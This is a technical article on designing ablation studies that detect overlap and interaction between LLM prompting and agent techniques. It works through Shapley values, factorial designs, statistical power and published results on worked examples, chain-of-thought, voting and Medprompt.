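Some failures are near misses that almost any change would fix, and these inflate the overlap between every pair of techniques. One check is to count how many of A's fixes also appear in a repeat run of the baseline. If B shares far more of A's fixes than a repeat run of similar size does, the techniques probably have something more specific in common.

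Two techniques can overlap completely. In *Less Is More*, the agent solved no task that the simpler method failed, on any of the three models with usable data. But different ways of prompting for mathematics often solve different problems. *Fill in the Blank* (2023) tested three prompts on word problems in which the model had to recover a missing number from the answer. The prompts solved many of the same problems, but none solved everything that another solved, and at least one was right on 66.9% of problems. *Plan, Verify and Switch* (2023) compared reasoning in words, in programs and in equations. The share of problems solved by at least one of the three could be more than 10% above the share solved by the best single method.

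These totals are upper limits on the combined gain, because a system that uses three prompts has to pick one of three answers and may pick wrongly when they disagree. Three samples from a single prompt would also solve more problems than one sample, so the fair comparison is between three different prompts and three samples from the best prompt.

### Step 3: classify the remaining failures

The next step is to find out why the model still fails. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, did this for visual puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new image. They read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test image or applying the rule. They then repeated the analysis with the model describing every image in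 words before it started reasoning. The table groups their results into perception and reasoning errors.

| Puzzles | Method | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50 tasks) | Images only | 39 | 5 | 44 |
| Mini-ARC (50 tasks) | With descriptions | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100 tasks) | Images only | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100 tasks) | With descriptions | 13 | 14 | 27 |

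On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but the model solved only 7 more puzzles because reasoning errors rose by 8. The extra reasoning errors probably came from puzzles the model had previously misperceived, rather than from worse reasoning. Counting only the earliest error in each failed puzzle therefore overstates how much fixing the first step will help on its own, and understates how much a better reasoning technique could add afterwards.

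Classifying a failure isn't enough to establish what caused it; that takes an experiment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that task difficulty may explain part of the association between early errors and later failure, because hard tasks tend to produce mistakes at many steps.

### Step 4: remove one suspected limit

In this experiment, the researcher supplies perfect or nearly perfect performance at one step and then measures the techniques again. If the model in the two-step example always receives the correct result of the first step, it completes 60% of tasks. The technique that improved the first step then adds nothing, while the one that improved the second step adds 30 points, up from 15, because tasks no longer fail at the first step. If two techniques both lose their gains when the researcher removes a limit, both were addressing that limit, whereas a technique whose gain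 stays the same was fixing something unrelated.

An early example is *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which found that models were poor at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. A test of self-correction without that help would have suggested that the models couldn't correct their work at all.

Wang and colleagues removed a perception limit on a set of puzzles called ACRE by giving the older model LLaVA-1.5 image descriptions written by the stronger GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% of the puzzles from the images alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's, not far from the 93% that GPT-4o solved by itself. In a sample of 50 tasks, all 9 remaining errors were in reasoning. This is good evidence that perception was holding LLaVA-1.5 back, although GPT-4o's descriptions may also have been easier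 to reason from. The researchers didn't try having LLaVA-1.5 describe the images and GPT-4o reason about them, so we can't tell from this result how much a better reasoner would have helped.

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) corrects perception and reasoning separately for 16 models. In one condition, the model reasons from the true attributes of each image, and in the other, a program with perfect reasoning uses the model's own reading of the image. The correction that helps more identifies the larger bottleneck. For Gemma 4 31B, true attributes gave a balanced accuracy of 0.849 and perfect reasoning gave 0.793, so perception was at least as much of a problem as reasoning. For most other Gemma 4 models, reasoning was the larger problem, so a diagnosis for one model may not carry over to another, even in the same family.

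The paper also shows that a one-way test can mislead, because a model that reasons badly will gain little from better perception even if it misreads many images. If a model perceives correctly half the time and reasons correctly 10% of the time, perfect perception raises its success rate only from 5% to 10%.

There may also be no single limit to remove. Liu examined 19 questions that an agent answered reasonably well with a search tool alone but failed once it had all five scaffold components. Planning hurt performance on 84% of these questions, memory and reflection on 68% each, and structured reasoning on 58%. On 13 of the 19, at least one component was safe to add but another was harmful, and the harmful one varied from question to question. Liu's experiments don't establish why, so a builder who removed the component that most often did harm would still have to test the rest of the scaffold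 again.

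## Designing an ablation that can detect overlap

An ablation compares versions of a system with different components switched on to find out what each component contributes. Smaller designs leave out at least one of the four scores needed to detect overlap between two techniques.

### What each design measures

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) compares several of these designs. It covers investment returns, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose parts can be switched on or off.

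| Design | Versions to test, for n components | For 5 components | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | n + 1 | 6 | Each component's gain over the baseline |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | The loss from removing each component from the full system |
| Cumulative | n + 1 | 6 | Each component's gain in one chosen order |
| Full factorial | 2ⁿ | 32 | Each component's gain in every combination |
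| Half of a factorial | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 16 | Average effects, with some interactions mixed together |

Suppose techniques A and B do the same job, and a score rises from 40 to 50 with either one or both. Testing each alone shows a gain of 10 points, which suggests a combined score of 60. Leave-one-out shows no loss from removing either, because the other is still there, but a builder who therefore removed both would lose 10 points. A cumulative ablation attributes all 10 points to whichever technique was added first. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a model to suit a task, reports that two of the system's inputs, a model's name and its description, each helped a good deal alone but added much less together. Leave-one-out hid this redundancy.

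Moehle and colleagues recommend the Shapley value, which averages a component's credit over every order in which the set could be added. It gives A and B 5 points each. Shapley values always add up to the combined gain, and identical components always get equal credit. They are a sensible way to divide credit, but they can't detect overlap, as three invented cases show:

| Case | Neither | A | B | Both | Gain alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value |
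|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the same job | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Their gains add | 40 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each needs the other | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. Comparing a technique's gain alone with the loss from removing it distinguishes them. For five components, measuring both takes 12 versions instead of the 32 in a full factorial, so it is a reasonable compromise when testing all 32 is impractical.

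Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, show how much the choice of ablation design can matter. Their agent translates theorems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a language that a computer can check. They used 400 theorems to test every combination of three tools: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for library definitions, and drafts from a specialised translation model. Adding search alone raised the share of faithful translations by 13.25 percentage points, but removing it from the full system lowered that share by only 1.75 points. Search and the compiler draw on the same installed library, so the error messages probably supply much of what a search would find.

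A tool's average gain can hide its overlap with other tools. Zhang and colleagues report a main effect of 6.8 points for search, meaning its average gain over all settings of the other two tools. Search adds 12.4 points without compiler feedback and 1.2 points with it, so the average understates the gain for a builder without compiler feedback and overstates it for a builder who has it.

A fractional factorial saves money by testing only some of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one for an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. The agent had four optional components: document retrieval, a cheat sheet of conventions, a validator it could call, and a final check that stopped it from finishing with an invalid file. The paper began with 8 of the 16 combinations, those with an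 even number of components on. These were enough to find that retrieval lowered the score by an average of 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The design has two weaknesses for detecting overlap. It never tests a component alone, so it doesn't measure individual gains, and it can't separate the interactions of certain pairs. In the four versions where retrieval and the final check are both on or both off, the validator and the cheat sheet are also both on or both off. Comparing those four versions with the rest therefore gives the sum of the two pairs' interactions. A fractional factorial is good for finding the few components that matter in a long list, but testing a pair for suspected overlap requires all four scores for that pair.

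### A worked example with three components

Liu's full factorial includes the eight scores needed for a three-component example. The example uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts. The components are tools (T), an instruction to reason in a structured way (SR), and reflection (R), which asks the model to evaluate its own work after each step. Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

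| Components | Score | Components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | T + SR | 0.217 |
| T | 0.284 | T + R | 0.212 |
| SR | 0.099 | SR + R | 0.054 |
| R | 0.050 | T + SR + R | 0.271 |

The individual gains are 0.237, 0.052 and 0.003, which add up to 0.292. The combined gain is 0.224, so the overlap across the whole set is 0.068. The three components can be added in six orders, and each order divides the 0.224 differently among them.

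| Order | Credit to T | Credit to SR | Credit to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, SR, R | 0.237 | −0.067 | 0.054 |
| T, R, SR | 0.237 | 0.059 | −0.072 |
| SR, T, R | 0.118 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| SR, R, T | 0.217 | 0.052 | −0.045 |
| R, T, SR | 0.162 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| R, SR, T | 0.217 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.198** | **0.027** | **0.000** |

A cumulative ablation reports only one of these rows. Reflection would look useful if it were added last, but harmful if it were added straight after tools. Its Shapley value is about zero because its good and bad effects cancel out.

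The example also shows that the 12-version compromise can miss an interaction. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowers the score by 0.067, but this is visible only in the middle of the factorial, where some but not all of the other components are on. Structured reasoning adds 0.052 on its own, and removing it from the full set lowers the score by 0.059, so from those two results it seems not to interact with anything.

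With three components there are also two versions of the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection, one with tools and one without:

- With tools: 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126
- Without tools: 0.054 − 0.099 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.048

The difference between them, 0.174, is the three-way term. It measures how much adding tools changes the way the other two components combine. The three pairs, each measured without the third component, have interactions of −0.119, −0.075 and −0.048, which total −0.242. Adding the three-way term gives an overall interaction of −0.068, a modest overlap.

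All eight scores come from a single run on 100 questions. In that run, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score of an agent with tools, but adding both brought it almost back to its level with tools alone. Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds, and the apparent synergy is much smaller in the mean scores.

| | Single run | Mean of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.284 | 0.233 |
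| T + SR | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| T + R | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| T + SR + R | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Interaction of SR and R, with tools | 0.126 | 0.045 |

Averaging over ten seeds moved none of the four scores by more than 0.051, but the interaction shrank by almost two-thirds. The two scores that are added in the calculation were both unusually high in the single run. If the four scores vary independently, the spread between seeds implies a standard error for the interaction of roughly 0.07 with one run and 0.02 with ten. The ten-seed value of 0.045 is therefore about two standard errors from zero, which is suggestive at best.

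Liu's table of ten-seed means covers only combinations with tools, so the three-way term can't be recalculated in the same way. If the interaction without tools stayed at −0.048, the term would fall from 0.174 to 0.093. Liu's 95% interval for the three-way term, from the single run, is 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls the finding exploratory.

### Why an interaction needs more data than a gain

Suppose a test has 100 questions and every version of a system gets about half of them right. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, because another 100 questions of the same kind could be a little easier or harder. If the errors are independent, a gain, which is the difference between two scores, has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. An interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is 10 points. A three-way interaction combines eight, so its standard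 error is 14 points.

By convention, a result must be about two standard errors from zero to be statistically significant. On this test, a gain would therefore have to reach 14 points, and an interaction 20. Interactions also tend to be smaller than the gains they modify. Detecting an interaction half the size of a gain takes eight times as many questions as detecting the gain itself, with a factor of two for the extra scores and four for the smaller effect. Scores of 40%, 60%, 55% and 72% fall 3 points short of additivity, and a test would need more than 4,000 questions for that shortfall to equal two standard errors.

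These calculations assume that each version answers different questions. Giving every version the same questions usually helps a lot, because the researcher can then calculate the interaction for each question, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Question | Baseline | A | B | Both | Contribution to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard for every version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
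| Easy for every version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed by A only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed by either technique | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fixed only by the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Very easy and very hard questions contribute zero to the interaction instead of adding noise. If 70 of the 100 questions contribute zero and the rest contribute +1 or −1 in about equal numbers, the standard error of the interaction falls from 10 points to 5.5.

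Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the model's answers, so a question that the model gets right half the time could land in almost any row of the table. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for a comparison of their overall scores to detect the difference. Either pairing the questions or averaging many answers per question lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two versions of the same model should usually be more alike than two different models, so an ablation may benefit even more.

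However, ten answers to each of 100 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 1,000. Standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as naive ones, according to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), cited in *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations. Researchers usually account for it by resampling whole questions. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep every version's answers to each question together, recalculate the interaction, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

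Zhang and colleagues used resampling to compute 95% intervals for the average effects of their three tools, which extend 3 to 4 points either side. An interaction between two of the tools, averaged over the third, should have an interval about twice as wide, or roughly 6 to 8 points either side. The 11.1-point overlap between search and compiler feedback is therefore very probably real, but the 5.9-point overlap between translation drafts and feedback could be due to chance.

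### Making the versions comparable

More data won't isolate a component's effect if the versions also differ in other ways, most commonly in computation. If reflection doubles the number of model calls, the system without it should also get twice as many calls, perhaps to make a second attempt or take a vote. Otherwise the ablation measures the combined effect of reflection and extra computation. In Zhang and colleagues' factorial, the version with no tools answers once, while the other seven work in a loop. Search's individual gain of 13.25 points may therefore include some benefit from working in several steps.

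Equal limits on computation don't guarantee equal use, so an ablation also needs to measure actual use. Once Zhang and colleagues' agent had compiler feedback, adding search raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But across the 384 theorems with complete logs, search cut compiler runs from 1,496 to 1,050 while adding 1,726 lookups. Whether search is worth keeping depends on how much computation a lookup takes compared with a compiler run, which an accuracy table doesn't show.

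Tuning can create an interaction or hide one. If developers refine prompts for the full system and then remove one component without adjusting the rest, the remaining prompts are still written to work with the missing component, so every component looks more necessary than it is. If they tune each technique alone and then join the prompts together, the combination is at a disadvantage and the techniques seem to overlap or interfere. Liu wrote the component prompts separately and acknowledges that optimising them jointly might reduce the interference. In a fair test, every version gets the same tuning effort, on questions that don't appear in the final comparison.

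Zhang and colleagues kept the core instructions identical and changed only the list of available tools. This prevents a gain from a better prompt being mistaken for a gain from a better tool, but the fixed instructions may still suit some combinations better than others. Rewording the instructions tests for this. Liu tried three wordings with the same meaning, and tools alone beat the full five-component system every time, by 3%, 20% and 13%. The ranking of six combinations was much less stable, with correlations between wordings of only 0.14 to 0.49. An interaction found with a single wording may therefore come from the wording rather than the techniques. Researchers who test several wordings should use matching ones across all versions and resample by question, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with its paraphrases.

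Finally, switching off a component should remove all of its function and nothing else. Liu's tools came with the instructions for submitting an answer, so versions without tools lacked those instructions, which partly explains their very low scores. The Shapley value of 0.198 for tools therefore includes some credit for being able to submit an answer. This also affects the three-way term, since half of its eight scores come from versions without tools. In Ho and colleagues' study, the validator and the final check ran the same test on the agent's files, so removing one left much of its function in place.

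### Choosing the best of many combinations

A full factorial produces many scores, and the highest is usually inflated by chance. Suppose all 32 combinations of five components are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest-scoring of the 31 smaller combinations will then, on average, score about 10 points above its true level. The full system's score has no such bias, because that combination was chosen in advance. At least one of the 31 will outscore it 97% of the time, even though the components make no difference.

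When the best subset outscores the full system, that is weak evidence of interference unless the researchers chose the subset on one set of results and tested it on another. Liu chose the tools-only subset from a single run, in which it scored 0.284 and the full five-component system scored 0.210. Over ten seeds, the scores were 0.233 and 0.177, a significant difference (p = 0.023). Excluding the run that suggested the comparison weakened the result only slightly (p = 0.046). This gap probably isn't just a product of selection, but Liu's other comparisons between a best subset and the full system rest on single runs.

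Ho and colleagues used 17 tasks to choose components and held back ten harder tasks for the final test. On the first 17, the validator plus the cheat sheet scored highest, at 0.921, only 0.011 above the agent with no added components. On the held-back tasks, that pair scored 0.768, which was better than the bare agent's 0.720 but slightly worse than the 0.781 scored by the validator plus the final check. The held-back results supported the claim that the components helped, but not that the chosen pair was the best.

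### A checklist for reading a published ablation

1. **Are all four scores there?** A claim about overlap between two techniques needs the baseline, each technique alone, and the pair, with everything else held fixed.
2. **What does "off" mean?** Check whether removing a component also removed an answer format, a loop or extra attempts, and whether another component still does the same job.
3. **Does the result depend on the scale?** Recalculate it with error ratios or odds if the gains are large.
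4. **Is there an interval for the interaction itself?** Error bars on the separate scores aren't enough. If the scores are independent and about equally precise, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score.
5. **Did every version answer the same questions?** If so, look for a paired analysis that groups repeated answers to the same question.
6. **Did every version have the same budget?** Compare calls, tokens and time actually used, as well as the limits.
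7. **Who tuned what?** Be wary if the developers tuned only the full system, or tuned on the test questions.
8. **Did the result survive a change of wording or seed?** One prompt and one run are a reason to treat any interaction as provisional.
9. **How many combinations did the researchers try?** If they picked the winner from a long list, rely on its score from fresh questions.

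## Stacking worked examples, reasoning prompts and voting

Before reasoning models, people often improved a language model's results by combining worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting and voting. The models in this section, such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, don't reason at length unless prompted to. Reasoning models such as o1-preview do so by default, so the results here are historical and aren't a guide to current systems.

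### How the three techniques fit together

Worked examples show the model what an answer should look like and, if they include reasoning, what steps to take. Reynolds and McDonell, cited in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), argued that examples mainly point the model towards a task it can already do, rather than teach it a new one. The model then solves the problem in its chain of thought, and voting averages out the errors that vary from one sample to the next.

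Voting adds little when a model answers without a chain of thought. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the most common letter over many samples will be the model's most probable answer. *Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, would produce the same letter.

With a chain of thought, greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, and other lines may more often lead to a different answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give an example from PaLM in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model was asked how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and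 the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a five-sample vote is right |
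|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 |
| 0.98 | 0.9999 |

The same prompt and vote can show synergy or overlap, depending on how hard the questions are, because voting raises a chance of success that is above one half and lowers one that is below it. A prompt that lifts a question from 0.4 to 0.6 gains 20 points for a single answer but 36.5 points under voting, which is synergy. If the prompt lifts a question from 0.9 to 0.98, the gain shrinks from 8 points for a single answer to less than 1 under voting, which is overlap.

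When many answers are possible, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, two right answers out of five are enough to win. The vote is then right at least 66% of the time. With only two possible answers, the vote would be right 32% of the time.

The formula is wrong when errors are correlated. Samples drawn separately from one prompt share whatever makes the question hard for the model, such as a false belief or a misleading example. The model's chance of being right therefore varies between questions, so the formula can't be applied to the average for the whole test. Suppose the chance is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. A single answer scores 60% on average, but a five-sample vote scores 57.7%, not the 68.3% the formula gives for 0.6.

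### Self-consistency in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested voting on chains of thought, which they called self-consistency, with four language models. For arithmetic, every prompt contained eight worked examples with written reasoning. They compared a baseline of one greedy chain with a vote over 40 sampled chains. The table gives accuracy on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and the easier MultiArith.

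| Model | GSM8K, one chain | GSM8K, vote | MultiArith, one chain | MultiArith, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% | 51.8% | 75.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

The gains are largest in the middle of the range, as the arithmetic suggests. LaMDA gained more than 10 points on GSM8K even though its single answers were usually wrong, presumably because its wrong answers were scattered over many numbers.

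Yes-or-no questions show that a model's errors are far from independent across samples. On StrategyQA, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%. If each sample had independently had a 75.3% chance of being correct on every question, a vote over 40 samples would have been right more than 99% of the time. PaLM must therefore have made most of its errors repeatedly on the same questions.

Voting helps most when the reasoning varies from one vote to the next. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled chains of reasoning, compared with 19.2% over 40 orderings of the same examples and 18.6% over three different sets of examples. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) likewise found that sampling the model's reasoning mattered more than varying the examples. Shorter chains leave less room for variety, so voting adds less. When the examples contained only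 equations, it raised LaMDA's score from 5.0% to 6.5%.

Sampling also makes a single answer less accurate, so part of the gain from the first few votes only makes up for that loss. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one random sample. A vote over five samples scored 24.9%, about one point above greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues also compared PaLM's direct answers with its chains of thought on language tasks where reasoning sometimes hurts performance. All the prompts contained examples.

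| Task | Direct answer | One chain of thought | Vote over chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE (a similar task) | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

On the first two tasks, a developer who tested chain-of-thought prompting alone would have dropped it and missed a combination that beat the direct answer. But the results don't establish synergy, because they don't include a vote over direct answers. *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) includes that vote, for prompts with examples. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered ChatGPT's score, while voting raised it both with and without the reasoning. The task was to find each feature that a review mentions and label the reviewer's opinion of it, so even direct answers were long enough to vary.

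### Examples and votes can fix the same failures

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), which introduced the instruction to think step by step, completes the comparison for examples and voting. One experiment tested the instruction on PaLM without examples, with and without a vote over 40 samples, alongside published results for prompts with examples. Every version in the table uses a chain of thought. SVAMP is another set of word problems.

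| Test | No examples, one chain | No examples, vote | Examples, one chain | Examples, vote | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.0% | 70.1% | 56.9% | 74.4% | −9.6 points |
| SVAMP | 63.1% | 80.5% | 79.0% | 86.6% | −9.8 points |
| AQuA | 36.1% | 46.5% | 35.8% | 48.3% | +2.1 points |

On GSM8K, worked examples raised accuracy by 13.9 points without voting, but by only 4.3 points with it. SVAMP shows the same pattern. On both benchmarks, the combined score is lower than predicted by adding the point gains or by multiplying the accuracy ratios, error ratios or odds ratios, so the gains overlap on all the usual scales. This may be because both techniques help with questions that the model can solve but sometimes gets wrong, for example by skipping a step or presenting the answer badly. On AQuA, examples made little difference with or without voting, so there was almost no gain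 to overlap.

Using both worked examples and voting still gave the best score on all three tests. Examples are better to add first because they only lengthen the prompt, while 40 votes require the model to generate 40 answers.

The overlap may not extend to weaker models. Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in LaMDA's example reasoning with random ones but kept the final answers. Correct examples beat the corrupted ones by 2.2 points with a single chain (17.1% against 14.9%) and by 4.3 points with voting (27.7% against 23.4%). The larger gain under voting fits the arithmetic for questions that a model usually gets wrong, but the difference between 2.2 and 4.3 points is small.

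Voting was a fairly safe addition on these older models. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) found that voting improved chain-of-thought results on every PaLM model and task tested, with and without examples.

### Medprompt

The best-known stack of these techniques is Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers built for GPT-4 in November 2023. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used it to answer multiple-choice medical questions without fine-tuning. Flan-PaLM had earlier combined the same three techniques on medical exams, but Medprompt also chooses examples to suit each question and uses GPT-4 to write the reasoning in them.

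The preparation happens once:

1. A separate model converts each training question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
3. If the answer is correct, the program stores the question, embedding, reasoning and answer. Otherwise it discards them, because the reasoning is probably faulty.

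For each test question, the program then does the following:

1. It computes the question's embedding and retrieves the five most similar stored questions.
2. It puts these in the prompt as worked examples, complete with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. It shuffles the order of the test question's answer options and asks GPT-4 for a chain of thought and an answer. It does this five times, with a new order each time.
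4. It submits the answer that GPT-4 chose most often.

Shuffling makes the chains more varied. It also counters the model's tendency to favor certain positions, such as option A, which ordinary self-consistency does not correct.

Nori and colleagues measured each technique's contribution on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added the techniques one after another, and Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the score at each stage.

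| Version | Accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Chains of thought added | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Similar examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Vote with shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

The paper credits chain-of-thought prompting with 3.4 points, and examples and shuffled voting with 2.2 points each, but the chart shows only 1.8 points for voting. The 2.2 figure for voting matches a larger version with 20 examples and 11 votes, which scored 90.6%, 2.2 points above 88.4%. That version's extra 0.4 points amount to about five questions.

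In the caption, Microsoft calls these contributions "additive". They add up to the total of 8.5 points, as the steps of any cumulative ablation must. The chart doesn't test whether the individual gains add, because it has no score for voting without examples or for chain-of-thought prompting alone. It also doesn't test the claim in the paper's introduction that combining methods "can yield synergistic effects".

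Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that the techniques are not statistically independent, so the order of testing matters, and that they chose the order subjectively, based on each technique's complexity. They describe Shapley values as a sounder way to divide the credit but leave the calculation to future work because it would require many more tests. They ask readers to treat the contributions as approximations.

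Examples and reasoning may work better together than separately, but the evidence comes from two studies that aren't directly comparable. In the earlier study, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found no benefit on medical questions from asking GPT-4 to think step by step without examples. Medprompt gained 3.4 points from chains of thought in the examples, but the earlier study used a different set of exam questions and a two-stage prompt.

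The gain from chain-of-thought also depended on who wrote the reasoning. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA using chains written by clinicians and 86.9% using chains it wrote itself. The chart shows 83.9% for random examples without any reasoning, so the clinicians' chains added nothing over that baseline, while GPT-4's own added about three points.

The baseline is uncertain by a similar amount. Nori, King and colleagues had reported 78.9% without examples and 81.4% with five random ones, both more than two points below the chart's figures for the same kinds of prompt. The Medprompt paper itself uses 81.4% when it compares GPT-4 with other models.

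The total gain is better supported than the estimates of how much each technique contributed. Nori and colleagues held back a fifth of each benchmark until the prompts were final. Average accuracy was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the ones they had worked with. On eight other tests, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, the full stack beat a prompt without examples by an average of 7.3 points.

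### The same stack on small models

Two groups tried Medprompt's components on small Llama models and got opposite results for examples. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, tested Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA. It provides all four scores for examples and reasoning, without voting:

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| Five random examples | 41.7% | 60.7% |

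Reasoning added more than 16 points with or without examples. Examples lowered the score by 5.7 points for direct answers but only 3.3 points with reasoning. The two techniques therefore have a small positive interaction, although scores were still higher without examples. Choosing similar examples raised the score only from 60.7% to 61.3%. Shuffled voting without examples added 2 points on a subset of 500 questions, and the study didn't test voting and examples together.

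Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2024) measured these steps separately in *Aloe*, using the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model scored 60.5% on MedQA with a plain prompt, 64.7% with a vote over chains of thought, and 71.9% with the full Medprompt stack. The last step, which added similar examples and shuffled the answer options, raised the score by 7.2 points.

The examples in *Aloe* contained reasoning written by a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, which may have made them more helpful. Voting over 20 samples may also have cancelled out some of the confusion that examples cause in a small model. That would be a real synergy, but testing it would require a vote without examples under otherwise identical conditions, including the shuffling. The figures for the full stack are probably a little high because they are the best of several configurations.

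### Tests of the full set of combinations

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, tested six of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the two that use voting over direct answers. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and 2,800 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Chain-of-thought prompting without examples scored well below a plain prompt, while chain-of-thought prompting with examples scored highest. Voting helped only when the prompt had no examples.

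This fits the overlap between examples and voting in the PaLM results, but the votes used only three samples. Even with independent errors and two possible answers, a three-sample vote raises accuracy only from 0.6 to 0.648. The researchers also marked answers by searching the text for certain patterns, such as a single capital letter in brackets. Some of the accuracy lost by reasoning without examples could therefore come from correct answers in the wrong format, though they describe the drops as unexplained.

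*NLPBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested all eight combinations on three models, using 159 multiple-choice questions from Yale exams on natural language processing.

| Examples | Chain of thought | Voting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50.6% | 72.3% | 40.3% |
| No | No | Yes | 37.1% | 59.8% | 23.9% |
| No | Yes | No | 52.8% | 74.1% | 39.0% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 38.4% | 62.9% | 28.3% |
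| Yes | No | No | 38.4% | 64.8% | 40.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 43.4% | 64.8% | 37.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40.3% | 62.9% | 41.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 44.0% | 66.7% | 39.0% |

On every model, using all three techniques together scored lower than using none. Without examples, voting lowered every score by 11 to 16 points. When examples were included, its effect ranged from a 3-point loss to a 5-point gain. Voting's effect was therefore 8 to 19 points better with examples than without, a positive interaction that is the opposite of the overlap on GSM8K and SVAMP.

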